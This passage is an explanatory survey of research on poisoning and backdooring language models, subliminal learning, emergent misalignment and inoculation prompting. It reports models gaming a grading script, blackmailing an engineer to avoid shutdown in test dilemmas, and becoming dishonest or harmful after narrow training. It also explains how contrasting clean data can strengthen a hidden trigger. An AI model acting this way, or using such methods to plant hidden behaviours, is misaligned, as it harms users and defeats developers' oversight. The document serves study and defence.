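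Draganov and colleagues ask whether more sophisticated behaviours need more poisoned data, and say that nobody can yet predict the minimum for any particular behaviour. There is no agreed way to measure sophistication or the amount of poison. One reader objected that sophistication depends on the model as much as on the poison, since no training example can make a model scheme if it isn't capable of scheming. If that is right, the same few examples could have more serious effects in a more capable model.

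Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that 250 poisoned documents would often be too few. In one run, with a different trigger and a model with 4 billion weights, they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. After all the later training, the model produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The command was a fixed piece of text, and they did not test behaviours that adapt to the situation, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program the model writes.

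Evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. At the higher dose, with the trigger that worked best, the command appeared about as often after three further stages of clean training as after the first. But Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated their German backdoor in Pythia by training the model to answer German questions in English, a stand-in for safety training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but later clean training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers deactivated it.

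## Why can the same examples do nothing in one training set and much in another?

In the experiments described so far, adding clean data either made little difference to a planted behaviour or weakened it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data strengthened it. Training a model on the poisoned examples alone had almost no effect, but training it on those examples together with clean ones of the same kind planted a working backdoor.

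### German replies from lists of numbers

The team told Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept a reply only if it was a plain list of 5 to 10 integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. (Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data with no visible connection to it.) For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

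The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these lists and asked the copies everyday questions. Copies trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, 72.0% of the replies to Michael were in German, and no replies to anyone else were. The clean lists alone had no such effect.

The team fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German replies was 0% at both ends of the range and peaked at 58.7%, with 30% of the lists poisoned. A second set of runs peaked at 46.0%, with 35% poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain. In a Gemma-3 model with 4 billion weights, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7% as the team added clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones.

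### Birds, digits and permission to cheat

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an obsolete one from an 1838 book. An earlier study found that training on such names can give a model a general 19th-century persona. After training on 600 of these examples alone, at most 10.0% of the replies to Michael showed the persona. The team then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asks the same thing and gets a name still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3% in Gemma, while the rate for James and Alice stayed at 6.1% or below.

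The AI judge that produced these figures was lenient. When a person checked 220 replies that it had counted as showing the persona in related Gemma runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent one. Many of the rest contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only in replies to Michael. The true rates are therefore probably well below the reported ones, but the difference between replies to Michael and replies to others is real.

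The third experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%. All runs had the same number of updates, so the network saw each poisoned digit about 38 times without the added digits and only about 8 times with them.

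The fourth experiment planted a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, under a prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes train with such prompts, hoping the model will cheat only when asked to. After training on 970 of these examples, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, up from 4.3% before training. The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary prompt. With this mix, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%, and one reply advised waiting when a child might have swallowed a button battery. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%.

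So 194 poisoned examples had a larger effect than 970. This is still the smallest of the four effects, and part of it comes from reporting each run at its worst point. Measured that way, even a model trained only on clean examples scored 5.4%.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Adding clean lists also lengthens training, which could have been the real cause. But Qwen never replied in German after training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. The researchers did not repeat this test for the smaller mixtures. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones never produced more than 4.0%. In the bird experiment, Gemma reached only 7.7% when the researchers kept the number of steps and the dataset size the same but cut the poisoned examples from 600 to 100.

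The trigger was also necessary. When the team removed the names from all prompts in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all nine, including some that had exceeded 90%.

Unrelated clean data mostly failed. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the German rate to 0%. In the digit experiment, replacing the clean digits from 0 to 4 with more correct examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 gave 6.2%. The match mattered less with the grading prompt, where general instructions gave 9.7%, but mathematics problems gave only 6.0%. In the bird experiment, the most effective clean data were the modern names of the birds whose old names appeared in the poisoned examples. In one comparison with Qwen, they produced the persona in 77.5% of replies, compared with 39.8% for other current names from the 1838 book.

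The optimizer also mattered. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, Gemma learned to answer Michael in German in 88% to 98% of replies, but with plain SGD it never did, at any of three step sizes. In the bird experiment, SGD produced a weak persona for everyone (8.8% for Michael and 10.1% for the rest). Clarke and colleagues can't rule out that the SGD runs trained too little. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found that subliminal learning in language models needs an optimizer that scales each weight's update separately. The gradient has a small, steady component toward the trait, and only such optimizers amplified it.

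### Task or trigger?

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a simple regression model. In every poisoned list, either the task (continuing a list of numbers) or the trigger (the name Michael) could account for the trait. Since the two always occur together, the poisoned data can't show which one matters. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation.

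Let 1 stand for the teacher's full trait, T for the part that the student attributes to the task, and L for the part that it attributes to the trigger (so L is not the loss here). Leaving out random noise, the student chooses T and L to minimise

n_p (1 − T − L)² + q n_c T² + a T² + c L²

There are *n_p* poisoned examples and *n_c* clean ones. The number *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, and the second is the error on the clean ones. The last two terms represent the pull toward the original model. This pull is as strong as the effect of adding *a* trait-free examples that contain only the task and *c* trait-free examples that contain only the trigger.

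At the minimum, the slopes for T and L are zero, which gives

c L = (a + q n_c) T = n_p (1 − T − L)

So the task's part T equals cL/(a + q n_c), and the part that the student fails to learn, 1 − T − L, equals cL/n_p. These two parts and L add up to 1, and therefore

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Everyday questions from Michael contain the trigger but not the number task, so only L affects the replies to them. The model assumes that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a strong feature and a name is a weak one, and a small change of weight on a strong feature goes a long way. The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500, which they chose rather than measured. With 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matching clean ones (q = 1), it gives

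no clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

5,000 clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.297) ≈ 0.63

100,000 clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

Without clean data, the student ties 30 times as much of the trait to the task as to the trigger. With clean data, tying the trait to the task raises the loss. L stays below 1/(1 + c/n_p), or about 0.77 here, however many clean examples there are, and this ceiling depends on the number of poisoned examples. That fits the results of Souly and colleagues, whose training sets already had plenty of clean data.

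In the digit experiment, the researchers poisoned digits from 0 to 4 with a patch and the label 7. The network almost always answered 7 on patched digits from 0 to 4, even when it trained without clean data. But without clean data, it also answered 7 for 83.5% of the unpatched digits from 0 to 4, because it had linked the label to the kind of digit. Adding clean digits removed that link, and the network then relied on the patch, which also made it answer 7 on 5, 6, 8 and 9.

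Measurements inside two of the Qwen students also fit the explanation. An instruction to speak German shifts the model's internal activity 736 units in a particular direction. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted one student 100 units in that direction for Michael and 51 for other names, and that student never replied in German. Training on the mixture shifted the other student 600 units for Michael and very little for other names.

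### What the regression model leaves out

Two results don't fit the formula. According to the formula, L can't exceed about 0.03 without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are, but Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and always did after training on 200,000. The formula also predicts that more data of both kinds will strengthen the backdoor. But when the teacher was a model trained to be misaligned only with Michael, the student was misaligned in 70% of replies after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, and in only 26% after training on 150,000 of each.

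The predicted peak is also at too high a poisoned share. For a dataset of fixed size, L is highest when the poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q), which is one half if the clean tasks match perfectly (q = 1). The measured peaks at 30% and 35% would require a q of only 0.2 to 0.3, which is surprisingly low for prompts that differ in little more than the name.

The formula also leaves out batches and optimizers. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned lists but not from 400. With 500 poisoned lists, doubling the clean lists to 200,000 almost eliminated the backdoor. The minimum for 100,000 clean lists is close to one poisoned list per batch, which suggests that contrast helps only while poisoned examples keep appearing in the updates. Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a hypothesis, and it explains why contrast is needed much better than it predicts the amounts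 needed.

Nearly all the language-model runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Nine runs instead trained all the weights of the 4-billion-weight Gemma. All nine learned the backdoor, but six lost it again as training continued. The experiments did not test full fine-tuning of larger models, pretraining, or whether names similar to Michael would set off the backdoor.

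Not every kind of poison needs clean data to work. Examples of risky financial advice alone made Qwen misaligned, and adding clean data only confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Conditional misalignment* when they diluted misaligned training data with harmless data. The resulting models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the training data.

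### Features that starve one another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a similar competition between features. In the two-weight model of a backdoor, every slope contains the factor σ(z) − y, the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer. Once one feature has made the prediction nearly right, that gap is close to zero, and the weights of the other features in the example almost stop changing.

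*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proved that in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the dominant one reduces what the network learns about the other. Its example is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network can fit every page by following the arrows, and training then does not push it to learn chess.

They also trained a network on coloured digits whose colour usually indicated the right label, and tested it on digits whose colour usually indicated the wrong one. It got 23.7% of them right, compared with 73.0% for a network trained and tested without colour. In another experiment, they shifted two groups of points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. After the shift, the network no longer used the vertical axis, and neither longer training nor switching to Adam changed this.

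In the number-list experiment, the task corresponds to the red arrow. Clean lists are like pages where the arrows point to bad moves, so the network has to learn something else that predicts the answer. Clarke and colleagues mention the resemblance but did not test whether starvation causes their effect. Their regression produces the same competition through a penalty on changing the model, and does not describe how training unfolds over time.

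### Why testing each part separately can fail

Many methods for judging training data assume that the effects of examples add up. *Datamodels* (2022) predicts a trained model's output with a linear function of which examples are in the training set. Influence functions are a standard way to estimate the effect of removing an example, and researchers usually sum these estimates to score a group. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) points out that methods that pick examples this way lack provable guarantees.

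Even the straight-line learner from the first section breaks the assumption. When it is fitted to the seven points of y = x² at whole-number x from −3 to 3, the slope is 0. Deleting the point at −3 raises the slope to 1. Deleting only the point at −2 leaves the slope at 0, but deleting it after the point at −3 raises the slope from 1 to 2. Deleting only the point at −1 lowers the slope to −0.13, but deleting it after the other two raises the slope from 2 to 3.

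Repeatedly deleting the point whose removal steepens the line most, then refitting, still finds the steepest line in this example. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a five-point example in which this method fails. The most influential point is not among the three whose joint removal changes the slope most, so a search that starts by deleting it can never reach the best three. Checking every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond each. For a single regression slope, though, the paper gives a fast method that always finds the best group. Interactions between points make the search harder, but a searcher who understands their structure can sometimes still find the exact answer.

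Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, worked out which pairs of examples interact. For a yes-or-no classifier, they approximate the interaction between examples i and j as

(σᵢ − yᵢ)(σⱼ − yⱼ) × similarity(i, j)

where σ is the predicted probability of a yes and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two similar examples have the same label, both errors have the same sign and the product is positive, which means that the examples are partly redundant. If the labels differ, the product is negative, and the pair helps the classifier more than the two separate effects would suggest. A poisoned list and a clean list are just such a pair, similar in form but different in the trait.

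To test the idea, Heo and colleagues chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting examples by adding up their individual influences gave an average score of 57.3 on seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from choosing at random. Taking interactions between examples into account raised the average to 66.9.

Additive estimates can be very accurate when the change to the data is small. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random 1% portions of a training set and predicted the results with correlations of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model. Such estimates need a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Going from no clean lists to 100,000 is a far larger change, and a searcher's choices aren't random.

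Useful data can also fail because of the data it is mixed with. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million weights memorized almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. At a 20% share, a smaller model memorized almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers argue that a model with limited capacity learns the web text first because that lowers the loss more. Using fewer biographies at the same share can help, because each one then appears more often. The share needed also falls as models grow, so a mixture that fails in a small trial model may work in a larger one.

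A recipe searcher who tested the German experiment's two datasets separately would get 0% from each and might discard both. Testing 20 candidate datasets separately takes 20 runs, but they form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, even before their proportions vary, so a blind sweep could easily miss the right mixture. A searcher who understands the need for contrast could build the missing dataset by collecting the same requests without the trigger or the trait.

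A finer-grained score would also help. With the illustrative constants, the first 100 clean lists would raise L from 0.03 to 0.09, which is probably too little to produce a German reply but may be enough to detect inside the model. A searcher who measured that shift could tell the mixture was worth pursuing while the visible score was still zero.

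## How can narrow or harmless-looking examples change a model's general behaviour?

Most of the planted behaviours described so far needed a trigger, such as a name or a patch. Other training data change how a model behaves in general, even on subjects the data never mention. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to express admiration for Nazis and suggest that AIs should enslave humans. They called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

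### Insecure code and bad advice

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans describes training examples in which a novice asks for simple Python code and the reply contains a security flaw with no warning. The team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 such exchanges, then gave it neutral prompts, such as a request for three thoughts about humans and AIs. According to the news site The Decoder, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Training on only 500 distinct examples had little effect.

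Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on the same insecure code produced essentially none when users had asked for it and given a reason, such as teaching a class. Insecure code therefore causes misalignment only when the model learns to give it to users who trust it not to. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a comparison model trained to accept them, so training had not simply removed its willingness to refuse.

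In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the correct answers did not make it misaligned. After fine-tuning on wrong answers about mathematics, science, health or cars, it gave misaligned responses to 56–71% of test prompts, compared with about 20% after training on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

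The effect can occur even when the model has no bad text to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each of its attempts, yet it became misaligned in several fields. A score carries much less information than a page of bad advice, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something already in the model.

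### Which character would write this?

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and fine-tuning changes which of them it draws on. To see how this would work, treat the model as a mixture of characters, where character c has weight w_c and gives reply y to prompt x with probability p_c(y | x). The share of an example's probability that comes from character c is

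r_c = w_c p_c(y | x) / p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability under the whole mixture. If each weight is proportional to e raised to an adjustable number θ_c, then a step of gradient descent on the example changes θ_c by

η (r_c − w_c)

A character gains weight whenever it makes the example more likely than the mixture as a whole does.

Suppose there are only two characters, a careful programmer and a malicious one, and the malicious one starts with a weight of 0.001. Let the careful programmer write insecure code 0.1% of the time by accident, and the malicious one 50% of the time on purpose. If the user asks for insecure code, both write it 50% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they give the pattern in the experiments. For the malicious character, r_c − w_c is

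insecure code that nobody asked for: 0.334 − 0.001 ≈ 0.33

the same code on request: 0.001 − 0.001 = 0

secure code: 0.0005 − 0.001 = −0.0005

Only the first kind of example does much to the model's character, which matches the two controls.

The character need not be bad. In a December 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", which were the source of the names Clarke and colleagues used. The model took on a 19th-century persona in its general behaviour, though the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. People who used those names also held 19th-century views and wrote 19th-century prose. Pretraining had presumably taught GPT-4.1 to produce all of these together, which would explain why it didn't learn only to use old names for birds.

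Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to extract 2.1 million features. They found the ones that became more active after training on wrong answers, then turned them up or down to see what changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made 57% of responses misaligned, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

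The toxic persona was more active in every misaligned model in the study than in any aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the code or health answers were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test at that point. An agent searching over training recipes could have used this kind of early signal in the German experiment.

No single feature reproduced the full behaviour of a fine-tuned model, however. Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but did not make it get more facts wrong, whereas the models trained on bad advice constantly made factual errors. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. Each fine-tuned model seems to have become a blend of characters that depended on its dataset.

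*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning broke the restraints developers had added after pretraining, and that the model went back to its default behaviour. Losing restraints may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models that never had them also become misaligned. Evans reports that base models become misaligned after training on insecure code, and more so than chat models tested in the same way. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on the misalignment test before fine-tuning, because of a few specific problems such as its replies to vulnerable users, and became broadly misaligned only after training on wrong answers.

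### Why the change spreads beyond the examples

A model could fit the insecure code perfectly by being malicious only when someone asks for code. Evans points out that nothing in the training data discourages a general change, since every example shows bad behaviour. That explains why a general change is possible, but not why gradient descent produces one instead of a narrow change.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad advice and looked for a solution that gave bad advice only on the training topic. Mixing in good answers on other topics did not produce one, but adding a penalty to the loss for any change in the model's output probabilities on other topics did. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted back toward the general one.

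In the experiments, the general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one for the same total change in the weights, and random disturbances to the weights degraded it less. Training the model to write in a technical style gave the same results, so the general solution's advantage isn't specific to harmful behaviour.

A model with two weights shows why efficiency matters. Suppose training has to shift the model's answers by an amount

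s = 3g + n

where g is a change to its general character and n a change that applies only to the training topic. The 3 (again invented) means that pretraining has made general character a more powerful control. Starting from zero, the slope for g is always three times the slope for n, so gradient descent moves g three times as far. The general part then contributes 3 × 3 = 9 units of shift for every unit from the narrow part. So 90% of what the model learns on the topic carries over to everything else. The remaining 10% appears only on the training topic, which fits Evans's finding that models are more misaligned when a question has the format of the training examples. A penalty on changes elsewhere makes g expensive, and n has to do the work.

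In this case the inductive bias does determine what the model learns, since it favours the broad solution over a narrow one that fits the data equally well. But the broad solution isn't the one a developer would choose. Changing the training schedule doesn't seem to help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that fitted the data as well and stayed better aligned. They could also partly predict the fine-tuned model's alignment on individual questions from the original model's internal activity on them, which is further evidence that the result depends on the original model.

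How bad behaviour spreads depends more on the kind of request than on its subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, wrote bad examples for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), making twelve narrow datasets. A model trained on one of them usually misbehaved most on the same task, whatever the subject. Training on bad tutoring also led to a good deal of bad advice, and vice versa, perhaps because both tasks involve telling someone what to do. Open questions, such as one about a risky investment, also produced more misalignment than requests that leave little room for it, such as summarising a passage of mathematics.

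Askin and colleagues then tested the role of earlier learning by using an artificial language, so that they could control everything a small model saw from the start of pretraining. The better the model had learned a task, the further bad behaviour on that task spread to new subjects. If the same holds for real language, a narrow dataset should affect a capable model's behaviour more broadly. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased with model size among models large enough to answer coherently.

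A small amount of training on good examples can reverse this misalignment. After Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. They then trained it on secure code, and the rate fell to 0.1% after 35 updates of four examples each. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of updates. Askin and colleagues also found that good examples of almost any task on almost any subject restored a misaligned model.

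The mixture of characters would behave like this too. If the malicious programmer's weight has risen to one half, an example of secure code gives r_c − w_c ≈ −0.17, a pull more than 300 times as strong as when the weight was 0.001. But a change of character doesn't remove everything the model learned along with the old one. The model that Wang and colleagues restored with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one they restored with secure code.

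### Owls in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which the German number lists relied on, works through data that gives a reader no hint of who might have written it, whereas insecure code and old bird names give some. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure with a model prompted to love owls. A fresh copy fine-tuned on that model's number lists then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. The method also worked with other animals and with trees, and with code or written reasoning in place of numbers.

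A student trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher also became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They read many of the examples and asked other models to look for hidden traits, but neither method reliably found any.

The effect usually depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Training on number lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The numbers therefore seem to carry a pattern that affects only models with closely related weights.

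The mathematics also points to the starting weights. Suppose the teacher is the original model plus a small change *a* to its weights. On some input, let J be the list of slopes of the model's output, one per weight. The teacher's output then differs from the original's by about J·a, the sum of each slope times the change in its weight. A student that starts as the original model and tries to copy the teacher's output takes the step

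Δw = η (J·a) J

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δw·a = η (J·a)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls or numbers. A student with different starting weights has different slopes, so the overlap is no longer a square and can have either sign. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this for one small step of gradient descent. In a corresponding experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits by copying a teacher, though it trained on no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

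This theorem covers direct copying of the teacher's outputs, but a language model usually learns from text sampled from the teacher, which is a noisier signal. Askin and colleagues gave students either a misaligned teacher's text, its full probabilities for each next token, or only its scores for text the students had written. The students picked up misalignment in all three cases, but least strongly from the teacher's text alone. When the researchers kept the teacher the same and varied the data, the data affected how much misalignment the students picked up, but the teacher determined where it appeared most.

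Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, the method that trains a small set of added weights. It notes that some of the most reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works. But Clarke and colleagues also planted their German backdoor in Gemma without LoRA, though it often didn't last. Draganov and colleagues even passed a liking for Catholicism and other targets from Gemma to GPT-4.1, an unrelated model. Their data consisted of ordinary answers to instructions, which leave more room than numbers do for hints that any model could pick up.

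### Advice that changed how a model acts

Developers can use the same kind of generalization to improve a model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, the model reads that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it could blackmail him to prevent this. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

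They first trained the model on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas, totalling 30 million tokens, in which an AI declined to misbehave. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses under an instruction that encouraged careful ethical reasoning, and deleted the instruction before training. In these responses, the AI still declined but also explained why in terms of its values. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the dataset to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

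Another dataset achieved the same with 3 million tokens. In its examples, the user has the ethical dilemma, Claude only gives advice, and nobody threatens to shut Claude down. Yet the model trained on them did as well on the tests as the one trained on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also did better on a broader assessment of bad behaviour.

Most of the benefit of the advice dataset came from the responses' explanations of why one choice was better than another, so the comparison doesn't show that advice is inherently better training material than direct practice. Claude had revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this revision, the rate was 19%, barely better than no training at all.

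Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Their explanation is close to the persona account. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, partly from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a different name, which lends this explanation a little support.

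An outer loop that scored models only on the three tests would not have distinguished the 3-million-token dataset from the 85-million-token one, although their effects differed outside those tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

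### Side effects that nobody was looking for

Data chosen for an ordinary purpose can also have harmful side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After release, the dataset turned out to have made the model more dishonest, and Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8.

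People are poor at spotting such data in advance. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects, and showed 64 of them to machine-learning researchers. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Such a model could help developers screen their data, but a searcher could also use it to choose data for its side effects.

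OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for playful language that happened to favour creature metaphors. Developers applied the reward only when the prompt asked for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common there as in other responses. During training, however, mentions increased by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

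Some of the text mentioning goblins then ended up in the fine-tuning data for later models, because OpenAI fine-tunes models partly on text that earlier ones produced. GPT-5.5 had the habit of mentioning goblins even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Developers passed the habit on without searching for a recipe that produced it or measuring it. They had rewarded one thing and kept the resulting text for another purpose.

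### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

The control experiment with requested insecure code suggests that training on bad behaviour changes a model's character less when a request in the prompt explains the behaviour. Developers can therefore use an inoculation prompt, such as the earlier one about passing a grading script, to request the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the prompt before anyone uses the model. In the mixture of characters, such a prompt makes the careful programmer as likely as the malicious one to produce the example, so neither gains weight.

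This is useful when an example teaches something good and something bad at once, such as well-documented code with a security flaw. Discarding every such example could leave very little to train on. But Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that, after inoculation, the unwanted behaviour can still appear under prompts that don't ask for it. They also found that the model may learn less of the wanted behaviour, because it links that behaviour to the special prompt too.

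Their improvement relies on a few clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In one of six experiments, they wanted a model to learn to answer in French but not in capital letters, from mixed examples that were mostly in French and all in capitals. They kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples and gave the clean ones a variety of ordinary prompts. Clean examples made up 5% of the dataset, but the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of the training run. Compared with standard inoculation, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts in all six experiments, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. In the three experiments with harmful advice, it also reduced emergent misalignment.

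The choice of clean examples matters a good deal. When the researchers deliberately put mixed examples among the clean ones, the model showed much more of the unwanted behaviour. Putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer isn't sure whether an example is clean. In the French experiment, when the clean examples were free of capitals but not in French, the model hardly learned to answer in French.

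Anyone who asks for the unwanted behaviour can still get it. To weaken it, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the mixed examples under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, and the behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion. Clarke and colleagues found the opposite when they added clean examples without the trigger. In the Dymkiewicz study, the clean examples include the trigger, which is the inoculation prompt, so training on them directly weakens the link between that prompt and the behaviour.

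## Can one work backwards from a wanted behaviour to the data that would produce it?

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the data first and then found out what the model had learned from it. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes the opposite problem, in which someone knows which model they want and looks for data that will produce it.

### Two examples instead of a thousand

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where numbers below the cut-off are labelled "no" and numbers above it are labelled "yes". Every label is correct, and the learner settles on any cut-off that agrees with all its examples. The number of examples it needs to get within a distance e of the true cut-off depends on who chooses them.

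Random examples lie about 1/n apart if there are n of them, and the true cut-off could be anywhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". The learner therefore needs about 1/e examples to locate the cut-off to within e. A learner that can ask for the label of any number can halve the remaining interval with each question, so it needs only about log₂(1/e) questions. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, a "no" just below it and a "yes" just above it, no more than e apart.

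| Wanted error | Random examples | Learner's questions | Teacher's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | about 20 | 2 |

Choosing the examples can reduce the number needed just as much in harder problems. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows that two examples can teach a support vector machine, a classifier that puts a flat boundary midway between two classes, any such boundary in any number of dimensions. It also treats data poisoning as a kind of teaching. A spammer who knows how a filter updates its threshold can act as its teacher by sending emails designed to move that threshold.

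### The teacher has to know the learner

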